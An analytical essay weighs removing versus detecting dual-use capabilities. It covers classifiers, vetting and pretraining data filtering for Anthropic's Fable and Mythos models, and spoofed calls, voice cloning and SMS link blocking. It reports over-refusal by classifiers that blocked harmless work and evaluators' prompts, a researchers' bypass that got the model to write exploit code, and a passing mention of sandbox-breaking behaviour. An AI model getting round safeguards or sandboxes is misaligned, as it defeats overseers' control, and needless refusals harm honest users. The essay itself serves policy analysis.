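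The launch announcement's one figure for the burden on users was that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure doesn't separate mistaken flags from correct ones. Suppose the true figure was 5%, and one session in 1,000 was malicious. Even if the classifiers caught every malicious session, 98% of flagged sessions would be harmless.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, a bypass that gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material.

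A wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model, which is what everyone would get if Anthropic withdrew Fable altogether. The rule for comparing removal with detection assumed that users lose as much from being wrongly flagged as from the model's removal, and the fallback makes that close to true. It also means the classifiers no longer have to identify attackers accurately, although Opus 4.8's answers must be safe enough to give to an attacker.

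Fallback rates vary widely around the average. Someone who uses Fable to plan holidays may never see a fallback, but Anthropic tells users who do routine security work to expect high fallback rates. At launch, Fable also passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. This reduced outside scrutiny of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

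Monitoring also reduced privacy for people whom the classifiers never flagged. To catch attacks that unfold over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. Some evaluators therefore withheld their confidential test questions. The earlier rule includes only the company's own cost of running detection, so a full calculation would have to add this loss of privacy.

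### The forced withdrawal

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it removed the capability for everyone by suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality.

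The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

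If those tests are right, users could turn to other models for nearly all of the behaviour that prompted the order, so the withdrawal prevented almost no harm of that kind. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have had other worries. It was also reasonable, three days after a release, to worry that a small bypass was the first sign of a larger one. A pause of a few days to find out would have been easy to defend, but nearly three weeks is harder to justify when a comparison with existing models could settle much of the question.

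The order was especially hard to justify for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that already had the model without Fable's hacking safeguards, so a way past those safeguards gave them nothing new. The order makes more sense if the concern was foreign access itself. The organisations lost a tool for scanning their own software, but the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. If they could still use Mythos Preview, they lost little, since Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, ahead of partners abroad.

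Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic did not say by how much. These extra interruptions for programmers may have been the episode's most lasting harm, and they came from blocking something that weaker models still did.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's work over those weeks as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues for a transparent process set out in law. It has also proposed grading each bypass on four criteria:

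- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

The first criterion in effect tests for displacement. According to Anthropic, the bypass that led to two models being taken off the market would have scored close to zero on it.

### One model for the public and another for the vetted

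Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos remained limited to vetted partners when Anthropic updated both models to version 5.1. In October, the company replaced the original arrangement with a Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. According to Anthropic's November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

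The public version has become less restrictive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% for security and 40% for biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's were for security.

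Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were false positives, and more than half of the old blocks may have been unnecessary. But the figures only count blocks, so they don't measure the share of blocked requests that are harmless or the number of dangerous requests that get through.

Vetting works by dividing users into groups with different base rates of abuse. This example uses the $500 of harm and 50% displacement from the earlier worked example, and assumes that 10% of requests for exploits from the general public are abusive, compared with 0.1% of those from vetted organisations. For the public, removing the function is better than leaving it unguarded if a legitimate request is worth less than about $28. For vetted organisations, removal is better only if a legitimate request is worth less than about 25 cents. If a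 legitimate request is worth $5, removing the function for the public and keeping it for vetted organisations is therefore better than applying either rule to everyone.

The weakness of this approach is that it can deny the better model to honest users. In an Anthropic test using 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and missed about 190, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3% and missed about 340. A small firm that never gets through the application may have to search its code with the weaker model, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the firm missed.

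Anthropic has partly dealt with this by offering Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, which scans code and tracks whether its owner has fixed the problems found. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme, and they get much of the defensive value without open-ended access to a model that writes exploits. It helps large customers more than volunteers, though maintainers of open-source software can apply for access separately.

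### Did the attackers simply use something else?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as attributing a fall in attackers' costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs, originally built by security teams to test their own defences, that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. The resellers sell access to commercial models without permission.

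Anthropic withheld its best model, Mythos Preview, and attackers managed with others. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Cheap models were good enough for that work, so many of these attackers would probably have behaved in much the same way if Mythos Preview had never existed. For them, withholding it probably didn't cause the kind of displacement that followed the closure of MrDeepfakes.

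Withholding was meant to delay attacks on flaws that nobody had yet found or repaired, and the evidence on that is more encouraging. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the statement three weeks later if the increase was mainly in faster attacks on old weaknesses.

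So the NCSC's findings do not show that withholding failed, and the surge in repairs suggests that it gave defenders useful time. How much it contributed is uncertain, because other AI tools were also finding flaws, and the free usage Anthropic provided might have led to many of the same repairs even if the company had released the model to everyone at once. But attackers would then have been searching the same code at the same time.

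Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits was always going to be temporary. If other developers merely kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would match it in about November 2026. Cheap open-weight models might take longer. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If that lag is measured from the American trend, adding it to November 2026 gives June 2027. If it is measured from the best American model, it overlaps with the time other developers need to catch up, and the date is still November 2026.

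As that date approaches, displacement rises towards 1 and withholding prevents less abuse. The repairs last, however, if people install them. An exploit developer can work from a flaw that is already public, so once attackers have this ability, organisations that are slow to update are in more danger than before. On December 1, the NCSC issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, and the NCSC urged organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

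Illegal resale can also defeat vetting. Anyone who takes over a vetted account gets the more dangerous model, because vetting checks the customer rather than each request. Classifiers still apply after a resale because they check every request. Vetted access therefore still needs some detection of misuse.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

Filters and vetting restrict who can use an ability but leave it in the model, and they do little for open-weight models. The alternative is to keep the model from learning the ability during training, as Stability AI tried to do with sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

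O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Some learned from ordinary text and others from text that had passed through a filter with two stages:

1. Software searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. Most documents contained few or none and went straight into the training data.
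2. A classifier examined the documents that the search had picked out, and the researchers discarded those it judged hazardous.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training because the slower classifier had to read only a small part of the text. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

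The filtered models were also hard to retrain on harmful material. Safeguards added after training often disappear after a few dozen steps of such retraining, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand.

The main limit is that a filtered model can still reason about information it is given, for instance through a search tool. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might infer missing facts or learn more from the few hazardous documents that get past the filter. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. The "unrelated" subjects also exclude the ones where honest users would lose most, such as vaccine research, which draws on the same virology.

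Later work has had mixed results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. This removed only about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on questions about such weapons, but left its useful abilities largely intact.

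*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes a method meant to reduce the damage from documents that a filter mislabels. The method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can delete after training. When some labels were wrong, it removed knowledge of biology from small models trained on Wikipedia with less harm to other knowledge than filtering did. If it works at a larger scale, a developer could train one model, keep those parameters in the copy for vetted users and delete them from the public copy, leaving much less for a jailbreak to unlock.

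Hacking ability is harder to remove than dangerous biological knowledge by any of these methods. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is concentrated in a fairly small body of specialised writing. But finding a software flaw requires understanding what a program actually does, as opposed to what its author intended, and programmers need the same understanding to fix ordinary bugs. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer who filtered out enough code to prevent hacking would also ruin the model for programmers, who are among its most valuable users.

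Filtering out only the writing about hacking would have fewer drawbacks, but it would probably achieve less too. A weak model might then lack known techniques for writing exploits, but a strong one could work many of them out. Developers also train models by having them practise programming tasks, and a model that learns to repair faulty code this way learns to recognise faults, whatever text it read beforehand. The main limit in *Deep Ignorance*, that a filtered model can still use facts supplied to it, is also more serious for hacking. The user of a filtered biology model would have to find the missing facts, but much of the information needed for hacking is in the target's own code, which anyone can download if the software is open source.

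## Phone calls with spoofed numbers and cloned voices

Telephone fraud also relies on a function with honest uses. Spoofing makes a call appear to come from a different number. Phone networks allow this because some callers have good reasons to do it. A call centre may ring customers on behalf of several businesses, and a plumber calling from a private line may want to show the firm's number.

Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, explains in *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) that a call carries two numbers. Phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call began, and the recipient sees the Presentation Number on their screen. A scammer abroad can set the Presentation Number to a British mobile number and send the call through a chain of intermediary companies. The company that brings the call into Britain often has no link to the network that issued the mobile number,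 so it can't check whether the caller is entitled to use that number.

A domestic number makes people more likely to pick up. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unrecognised British mobile number, compared with 8% for a number with an unfamiliar foreign code.

Voice cloning helps the scammer once the victim has answered. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, sometimes only a few seconds long, and generate whatever speech the scammer chooses. A parent may believe a story in their daughter's cloned voice that they would question if they heard it from a stranger.

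Phone companies can block foreign calls that show a domestic number, which removes a capability, or they can try to verify that the caller has the right to use the number. Neither measure addresses cloned voices, which software or the listener must recognise as synthetic.

### Singapore's block

In May 2021, Singapore's communications ministry told parliament that it was not feasible to block every foreign call showing the country's +65 prefix. The ministry said this would also affect honest callers, such as Singaporeans calling home while travelling and local businesses with call centres overseas (MCI, 2021). Its answer did not include an estimate of how many such calls there were.

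Singapore's phone companies began blocking spoofed +65 calls wholesale in December 2022. The telecoms regulator, IMDA, counted around 700 million international calls with the prefix in the first nine months of 2022 and 18 million in the same months of 2023, a drop of 97%. The 18 million includes 12 million calls that the companies judged to be spoofed and blocked, as well as about six million that got through, so the drop mainly reflects scammers who stopped trying.

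Those six million calls are also a rough estimate of the legitimate traffic the ministry had worried about. If there was about as much in 2022, it made up less than 1% of that year's +65 calls from abroad. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some of the 12 million blocked calls may also have been legitimate, but even the two groups together, 18 million calls, would be under 3% of the 2022 total.

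A way to let honest calls through is valuable even when 99% of calls are fraudulent, because most scam calls achieve nothing and the average harm from one may be tiny. Suppose it is five cents, and half of the blocked scam calls succeed by another route. With about 116 fakes for each honest call, blocking everything prevents about $3 of harm per honest call blocked, so it is better than doing nothing only if an honest call is worth less than that. Some travellers' calls home are worth more.

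IMDA's figures do not measure total scam calls or the money people lost. Reported scams of all kinds rose by 68.3% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, while losses fell by 9.6%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Both changes are weak evidence of the block's effect, because most scams start online, and only 9.7% began with a phone call in the first half of 2026.

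There is better evidence of displacement. MCI (2024) reported that scammers had "quickly changed their tactics" and were calling from inside the country on illicitly bought local SIM cards. These calls show a genuine local number and lack the +65 prefix that had hinted a spoofed call came from abroad. Singapore Law Watch's *Tougher laws for those who misuse SIM cards for scams, other crimes* reports that more than 23,000 local lines were involved in scams and other cybercrime in 2023, four times as many as in 2021. Some of that growth may have come before the block.

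A scammer who switches to local SIM cards makes more convincing calls, but someone has to obtain each card in Singapore, and the authorities can disconnect it. They disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related lines in 2025, according to MDDI (2026), the ministry's successor. Since February 2026, a person can register at most ten postpaid cards across all phone companies. People who supply cards to scammers can now be caned.

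Scams that began with a phone call fell by 19% from 2024 to 2025, then by 49.1%, to 1,631 cases, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The crackdown on SIM cards probably contributed, though banks and police introduced many other measures over the same period. Scammers still find usable numbers. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Telephone Numbers* (July 2026) warned of calls from eight-digit numbers beginning with 3. At least 12 victims had lost a total of about S$274,000 since May.

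Singapore's phone companies also let customers block all calls from foreign numbers, and over 1.3 million subscribers have done so, according to MDDI. An IMDA leaflet says that calls from Singaporeans roaming on foreign networks still get through. Someone with family in Malaysia can leave the block off.

### Finland checks, Britain hides the number

In July 2021, about 75% of international calls to Finnish numbers used spoofed caller IDs, according to Elisa and Traficom's *Scam call and payment fraud prevention*, an application for a European crime prevention award. Elisa is Finland's largest phone company, and Traficom is the regulator. The scammers worked almost entirely on weekdays during office hours.

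In 2021, the Finnish phone company Elisa began blocking calls from abroad that spoofed Finnish numbers. The regulator, Traficom, then made blocking compulsory in two stages. From July 2022, phone companies had to block foreign calls that misused Finnish landline numbers. Mobile numbers took until October 2023, because a call from abroad with a Finnish mobile number may come from a real customer on holiday, and the companies had to build a check for this. ENISA's *Overview of spoofing in Finland* (2024) reports that they restrict the use of Finnish numbers abroad but let through roaming traffic and identified customers.

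Businesses with internet-based phone systems faced some extra work. In *Traficom and telecom operators cooperate to tackle phone scams*, the Finnish business owners' federation Suomen Yrittäjät advised those that bought services from cloud providers to check their contracts before the first stage began.

Finns reportedly lost over €7 million to these calls in 2020 and 2021, and filed more than 1,500 crime reports. In 2022, the proceeds fell below €3,000. The award application credits the blocking, but Elisa sells its system to other countries, and the timing complicates that explanation. Losses had almost vanished by the end of 2022, when the nationwide rule still covered only landline numbers and Elisa had about 40% of the market. Yet Traficom reported that the mobile rule stopped up to 200,000 scam calls a day in its first two weeks, in October 2023. Either a very large number of spoofed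 calls had been earning almost nothing, or the loss figures leave out some of the fraud. The second is plausible, since Traficom attributes €7.1 million of losses in 2020 and 2021 to technical support scams alone.

Elisa alone has blocked nearly 26 million scam calls since 2021, according to TelecomDrive's *How Elisa Innovation is Stopping Scam Calls in Finland*. Some scammers have adapted by showing foreign numbers. In TelecomDrive's *Call blocking solution from Elisa reveals phone scammers’ playbook*, Elisa's security chief describes scammers who call the same person from several countries' numbers in quick succession. If Finns distrust unfamiliar foreign numbers as much as Britons do, these numbers work less well for scammers than Finnish ones.

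Britain had rules against spoofed landline numbers before it had any for mobiles. When BT started blocking calls from abroad that showed British landline numbers, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month. Ofcom's latest landline guidance took effect in January 2025, but it exempted mobile numbers to protect roaming customers. The regulator thinks it very likely that some criminals have since switched to mobile numbers.

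Early in 2026, Ofcom asked the mobile networks how many calls from abroad arrived showing British mobile numbers, and how many calls they knew their own roaming customers had made. The first figure was about six times the second, ranging from four to thirteen times across individual networks. Not all of the excess is fraud, because some businesses use "virtual" mobile numbers, which aren't tied to a physical phone, and their calls may start in a foreign data centre.

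Ofcom decided against blocking unverified calls because this would cut off some real customers. Calls that roaming customers make over 4G or 5G pass through their home network, which checks the number automatically, but calls over 2G and 3G may not. Ofcom also rejected a live database of everyone roaming abroad because of its cost, complexity, and privacy and security risks. Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia do check callers' roaming status by querying the network that owns the number.

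From July 15, 2027, British phone companies should mark the number as withheld on any unverified foreign call that shows a British mobile number. The call still connects, so honest callers lose little, though some recipients have services that reject withheld calls. Callers rejected this way can use a messaging app.

The milder measure also does less to stop scams. In Ofcom's survey, 17% of people said they were likely to answer a withheld call, compared with 24% for an unrecognised British mobile. If people behave as they say, scammers would lose fewer than a third of the calls that people now answer. The consumer group Which? objected that the change would do little to protect the 17%. Ofcom replied that even people who answer will have less misplaced confidence in the caller. That is reasonable, since a scammer claiming to be a local recruiter is less believable if the number is hidden.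 Ofcom estimates that call scams cost Britons about £200 million a year, but can't tell how much of this involves spoofed mobile numbers.

### Signing calls in the United States

The United States chose authentication. Its regulator, the FCC (Federal Communications Commission), required phone companies to introduce a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

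1. The company that places the call on the network decides how much it can vouch for. An A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but not the right to the number, and a C means that it can vouch for neither.
2. It puts the grade, the number and its own name into a small file, signs the file digitally and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
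3. The file travels with the call through any intermediary companies.
4. The recipient's company uses a public key to check the signature, which shows who vouched for the call and whether anyone has altered the file. It can then use the grade in deciding whether to block or label the call.

In principle, signing calls burdens honest users less than a block does, because an overseas call centre can still show its client's American number if a company will vouch for it. But the signature is lost when a call crosses older equipment that doesn't use internet technology. In December 2025, only about 42% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Among the largest companies, however, TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls were signed and verified.

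A valid signature also doesn't show what the caller intends. The FCC cites evidence that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific sources of robocalls (automated calls) carried an A. In the December figures, about 72% of all signed calls had one. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that an A doesn't indicate an honest caller and may be slightly more common among the worst sources. A robocaller can rent real numbers and get an A legitimately, or use a phone company that gives an A to anyone who pays.

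The FCC is now considering something closer to removal. In October 2025, it proposed to make sure consumers know which calls come from abroad. According to Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners*, it is also asking whether to ban American numbers on foreign calls or give those calls their own area code. Offshore call centres would lose most from a ban. A separate area code would let them continue, but people would probably learn to ignore it.

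### Recognising a cloned voice

None of these measures would catch a scammer who calls from a genuine number using a cloned voice, and people are poor at recognizing cloned voices. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

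Software that detects cloned voices can do much worse on new material than on familiar material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* took openly available detectors that had done well on older laboratory recordings and tested them on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. The audio detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of how reliably they ranked fakes above real recordings, which put them not far above guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Detection is harder still on phone calls, because the line compresses the sound and discards some of the detail a detector could use.

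If cloned voices are rare among ordinary calls, as seems likely, even a good detector would be wrong about most of the calls it flagged. Its flags might justify a quiet warning on the screen but not cutting off the call. Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag harmless calls, including every call from people who have lost their speech and use synthetic voices to talk to their families.

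Checking the caller by another route is usually easier. A family can agree on a password, or the person who answers can hang up and ring the relative back. Singapore's police brief describes an automated version, in which major banks send a notification through their apps when they call a customer. If no notification appears, the customer has reason to doubt the caller, however convincing the voice or the number.

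### Voice Engine and voice logins

In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and said it would not release the model widely for the time being. A small group of partners could use it if they agreed not to imitate people without consent. A year later, it was still in limited preview.

By the time OpenAI withheld its voice-cloning tool, doing so could prevent very little. ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public since 2023, and anyone could download XTTS, an open-weight model that needed about six seconds of speech to clone a voice. A scammer refused by OpenAI could use either one instead. Withholding the tool may have kept cloning away from some impulsive users of OpenAI's far more popular products, but nobody has measured that effect.

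Most honest users could go elsewhere too, so they lost little. The people with most at stake are those who are losing their speech or have lost it. Restricted access still let one of OpenAI's partners, a health system in Rhode Island, use Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young woman with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project.

A common safeguard would have excluded her. Some cloning services ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud to prove that the voice is theirs and that they consent. This is a good check against fraud because a scammer can't make the victim's daughter read the sentence, but it also excludes people who can no longer speak clearly. Apple's Personal Voice, introduced in 2023, had the same limitation because it originally required about 15 minutes of reading aloud. It suits people who know they will lose their speech, but not those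 who lose it suddenly. For them, a clinic or speech therapist could vouch for consent instead.

In its announcement, OpenAI also urged banks to phase out voice login for accounts. The journalist Joseph Cox had already used a clone of his own voice to access his Lloyds Bank account in 2023. Removing voice login is easier to justify than withholding Voice Engine. A voice login system has to distinguish the customer from a clone on every call, and one missed clone can give a thief access to an account. Banks have good substitutes, such as approval in an app, which a thief who has only a recording of the customer can't use. Some customers lose out, especially blind people and those who find screens difficult, so banks need to keep an accessible alternative.

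In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move money, which he called a crazy thing to be doing.

### The fake Biden call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in a clone of President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. The spoofed caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

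On February 8, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's prior consent to use one in a robocall. The ruling made an existing restriction explicit and left voice cloning legal. It removed an ambiguity that defendants might have used in court, but a fraudster who calls from abroad with a spoofed number is already breaking the law and doesn't expect to be found.

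The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the Biden call, $6 million under its rules against spoofing, so the fine did not depend on the new ruling about voices. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network with an A-level attestation, agreed to pay $1 million and follow stricter procedures.

Regulators can reach phone companies more easily than anonymous callers, and a small number of companies may account for most illegal calls. The FCC's 2026 document cites an analysis by ZipDX, a conference-call company, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined and 45 accounted for 90%. The FCC's database lists nearly 11,000 registered providers.

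In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to investigate any other company before carrying its calls. They would collect and check details of its owners, finances and past investigations, then keep monitoring its traffic. The FCC also proposed requiring phone companies to refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. If no one will carry a provider's calls, its honest customers have to switch providers, but they can still make calls and display numbers they have the right to use.

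## Blocking links in text messages in the Philippines and Singapore

Most scam texts depend on a link to a fake bank or prize page that collects card numbers and passwords. This is called phishing, or "smishing" when it arrives by text. A phone company that blocks links in texts stops most of these scams, but it also stops people from texting each other legitimate links, such as a link to a map.

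In September 2022, the Philippine phone company Globe took that step. Its rival Smart refused to.

### Globe's block and Smart's refusal

Until then, Globe had relied on detection. Its filters stopped 784 million unwanted texts between January and July 2022, and it cut off access to malicious sites when people reported them. Globe told customers that the second method was "very reactive" and admitted that some scam texts got past the filters. The regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), also favoured detection. On September 12, it told phone companies to block links to sites that a government database listed as malicious, according to BusinessWorld's *NTC orders telcos to deactivate, block links in scam text messages* (2022).

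On September 28, Globe stopped delivering any person-to-person text with a clickable link. The rule covered all 92 million of its customers and texts from every network, even those from known contacts. Globe knew of no other operator in the world that did this. It advised people to share links through apps such as Viber and WhatsApp instead, which didn't help those without a smartphone and a data plan.

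Legitimate businesses, including banks, the e-wallet GCash and Globe itself, could still include links in application-to-person messages, the industry's term for texts sent from computer systems.

William Yu, a network security expert quoted in *Amid text scams, Globe to block SMS with clickable links*, called the block "a hammer" and "quite crude", but thought the problem was severe enough to justify it. Lito Averia, a cybersecurity expert, feared that Globe would scan everyone's texts, which he considered an unconstitutional intrusion. That objection applies at least as strongly to detection, because a scam filter has to judge a message's wording, while software can spot a link without examining anything else in the message.

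Smart said a blanket block could "cripple" its customers' "ability to connect", according to Inquirer's *No to blanket SMS blocking, says Smart*. It barred URL shorteners, which can hide a link's destination, from its broadcast service for businesses. It also suspended companies that send bulk texts for others, known as aggregators, if they had been involved in scams. Smart's new restrictions applied to business traffic, which Globe's new rule did not cover.

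For the next year, Globe's customers had the block and Smart's did not, which was close to a natural experiment. But the complaint figures that the NTC gave the Senate in September 2023 were national totals, so they can't show whether Globe's customers fared better. The experiment ended when the NTC, in a memorandum dated September 27, 2023, told all networks to block texts containing clickable links. Globe (2023) publicised the memorandum on October 18. Legitimate business messages still got through, according to TelecomTV's *How Globe Telecom is tackling scams and fraud*.

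### What the blocked texts show

Globe blocked 32.2 million texts with links in about the first two weeks. Manila Bulletin's *Globe blocks 32.2M scam texts in 2 weeks* (2022) quotes the company's security chief, Anton Bonifacio, calling this "empirical proof that our security measure was warranted". But the count shows only how many texts with links people sent, because the rule blocked every person-to-person text with a link, whether or not it was a scam.

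Globe's older filters blocked about nine million texts a day in September, or 270.5 million in total, nearly all of them before the new rule took effect. The new rule blocked about two million a day, some of which the filters would have caught anyway. Globe has not said how many were scams that the filters would have missed.

The monthly averages below show what happened to the traffic afterward. They come from totals the company announced and include everything it blocked, with or without links.

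| Period | Texts Globe blocked per month |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 270 million |
| October–December 2022 | about 480 million |
| April–June 2023 | 368 million |
| January–March 2024 | 121 million |
| April–June 2024 | 79 million |

These numbers rose in the months after the block and dropped steeply only after the middle of 2023, so the block probably did not discourage scammers quickly.

Even that drop is ambiguous, because a filter blocks fewer texts both when scammers send fewer and when they learn to get past it. Customer reports help to distinguish the two. The number of SIM cards that Globe deactivated after customers reported them fell from 4,054 in the second quarter of 2023 to 504 a year later, which suggests that scammers were sending fewer ordinary texts. Globe's *Decline in Blocked Spam SMS Indicates Migration of Scammers to Other Channels* (2024) attributes the drop to scammers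 moving to other channels.

Smart blocked more than 955 million scam texts in the first quarter of 2026, according to InsiderPH's *Smart blocks nearly 1 billion scam texts as fake tower threats rise*. That total may include harmless texts with links, now that the NTC's order covers Smart as well, but it still suggests that not all scammers had given up on ordinary texting.

### From chat apps to fake cell towers

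The first adaptation took days. By October 2022, Globe was already reporting that fraudsters had begun to word their messages differently.

Scammers then moved to chat apps, Apple's iMessage and RCS (Rich Communication Services, a newer form of messaging on Android phones), all of which use the internet. Globe's *Where Are All the Scam and Spam Messages Coming From* (July 2024) says the shift began after the link block and continued when the company restricted business texts. Phone companies can't filter these messages, and senders can use foreign numbers. Globe had recommended iMessage and Google's Messages app to customers who wanted to share links, so honest users and scammers ended up with the same substitutes.

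By 2024, scammers were also bypassing the phone companies with fake cell towers, known as IMSI catchers after the subscriber identity number stored on a SIM card. Manila Bulletin's *Spoofed cell numbers explained* (2025) and a June 2026 investigation published by PCIJ, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, describe how they work:

1. A scammer parks a van containing a small transmitter in a crowded area, or drives it around.
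2. Phones within roughly 500 metres connect to the transmitter as if it were a real tower.
3. The device pushes them from 4G or 5G down to 2G, an older and much weaker protocol.
4. It then sends them a text under any name the scammer chooses. If that is a bank's name, the text appears in the phone's existing conversation with the bank.

Because the text never crosses Globe's or Smart's network, no filter or link block can stop it.

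In May 2026, a woman whom PCIJ calls Marie received a text saying that her credit card points were about to expire. She chose a cheap mobile phone as her reward, entered her card details to pay 55 pesos for shipping, and was billed more than 19,000 pesos. Filipinos had learned to distrust links from unknown numbers, but this text appeared in her bank's own thread, where the exemption for businesses meant that a link could be genuine.

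The rule for comparing removal with detection assumes that abuse does the same harm after it moves, but a scam message sent through a fake cell tower probably does more harm than the one it replaces. Hypothetically, if one in ten blocked scam messages returned through a fake tower and each was ten times as likely to deceive someone, the block would have no net benefit. The real figures may be more favorable, since a van carrying a fake tower reaches far fewer people than a bulk text. Using a van also exposes the scammer to arrest. Since the start of 2025, a police cybercrime unit has carried out 19 operations, arrested at least 22 people and seized at least five IMSI catchers and 53 "text blasters".

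Globe's current security chief, Garrett Silao, told PCIJ that fake towers were "the next evolution" after measures such as the link block. He is probably right that the block encouraged them, but it can't be the only cause, because criminals have used the same technique in various other countries, according to the trade publication Commsrisk.

Scams overall remain extremely common. In a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 84% of Filipino adults had encountered a scam attempt in the past year (Quiambao, 2026, *84% of PH adults encountered scams in past year*). Scammers were increasingly using messaging apps, social media and e-wallets.

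### SIM registration and the raids on scam centres

Two other measures in the same years make it harder to isolate the effect of blocking links. From December 27, 2022, a new law required people to register their SIM cards. Inquirer's *Text scam complaints drop since implementation of SIM registration law* (2023) reported in March that complaints to the NTC had fallen from 1,500 a day to 100, and the NTC credited the law.

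Complaints rose sharply after SIM registration closed in July 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Scam complaints declined, then surged after SIM registration* (2023). Globe's link block was in force during both the earlier fall and the rebound, so it is a poor explanation for either.

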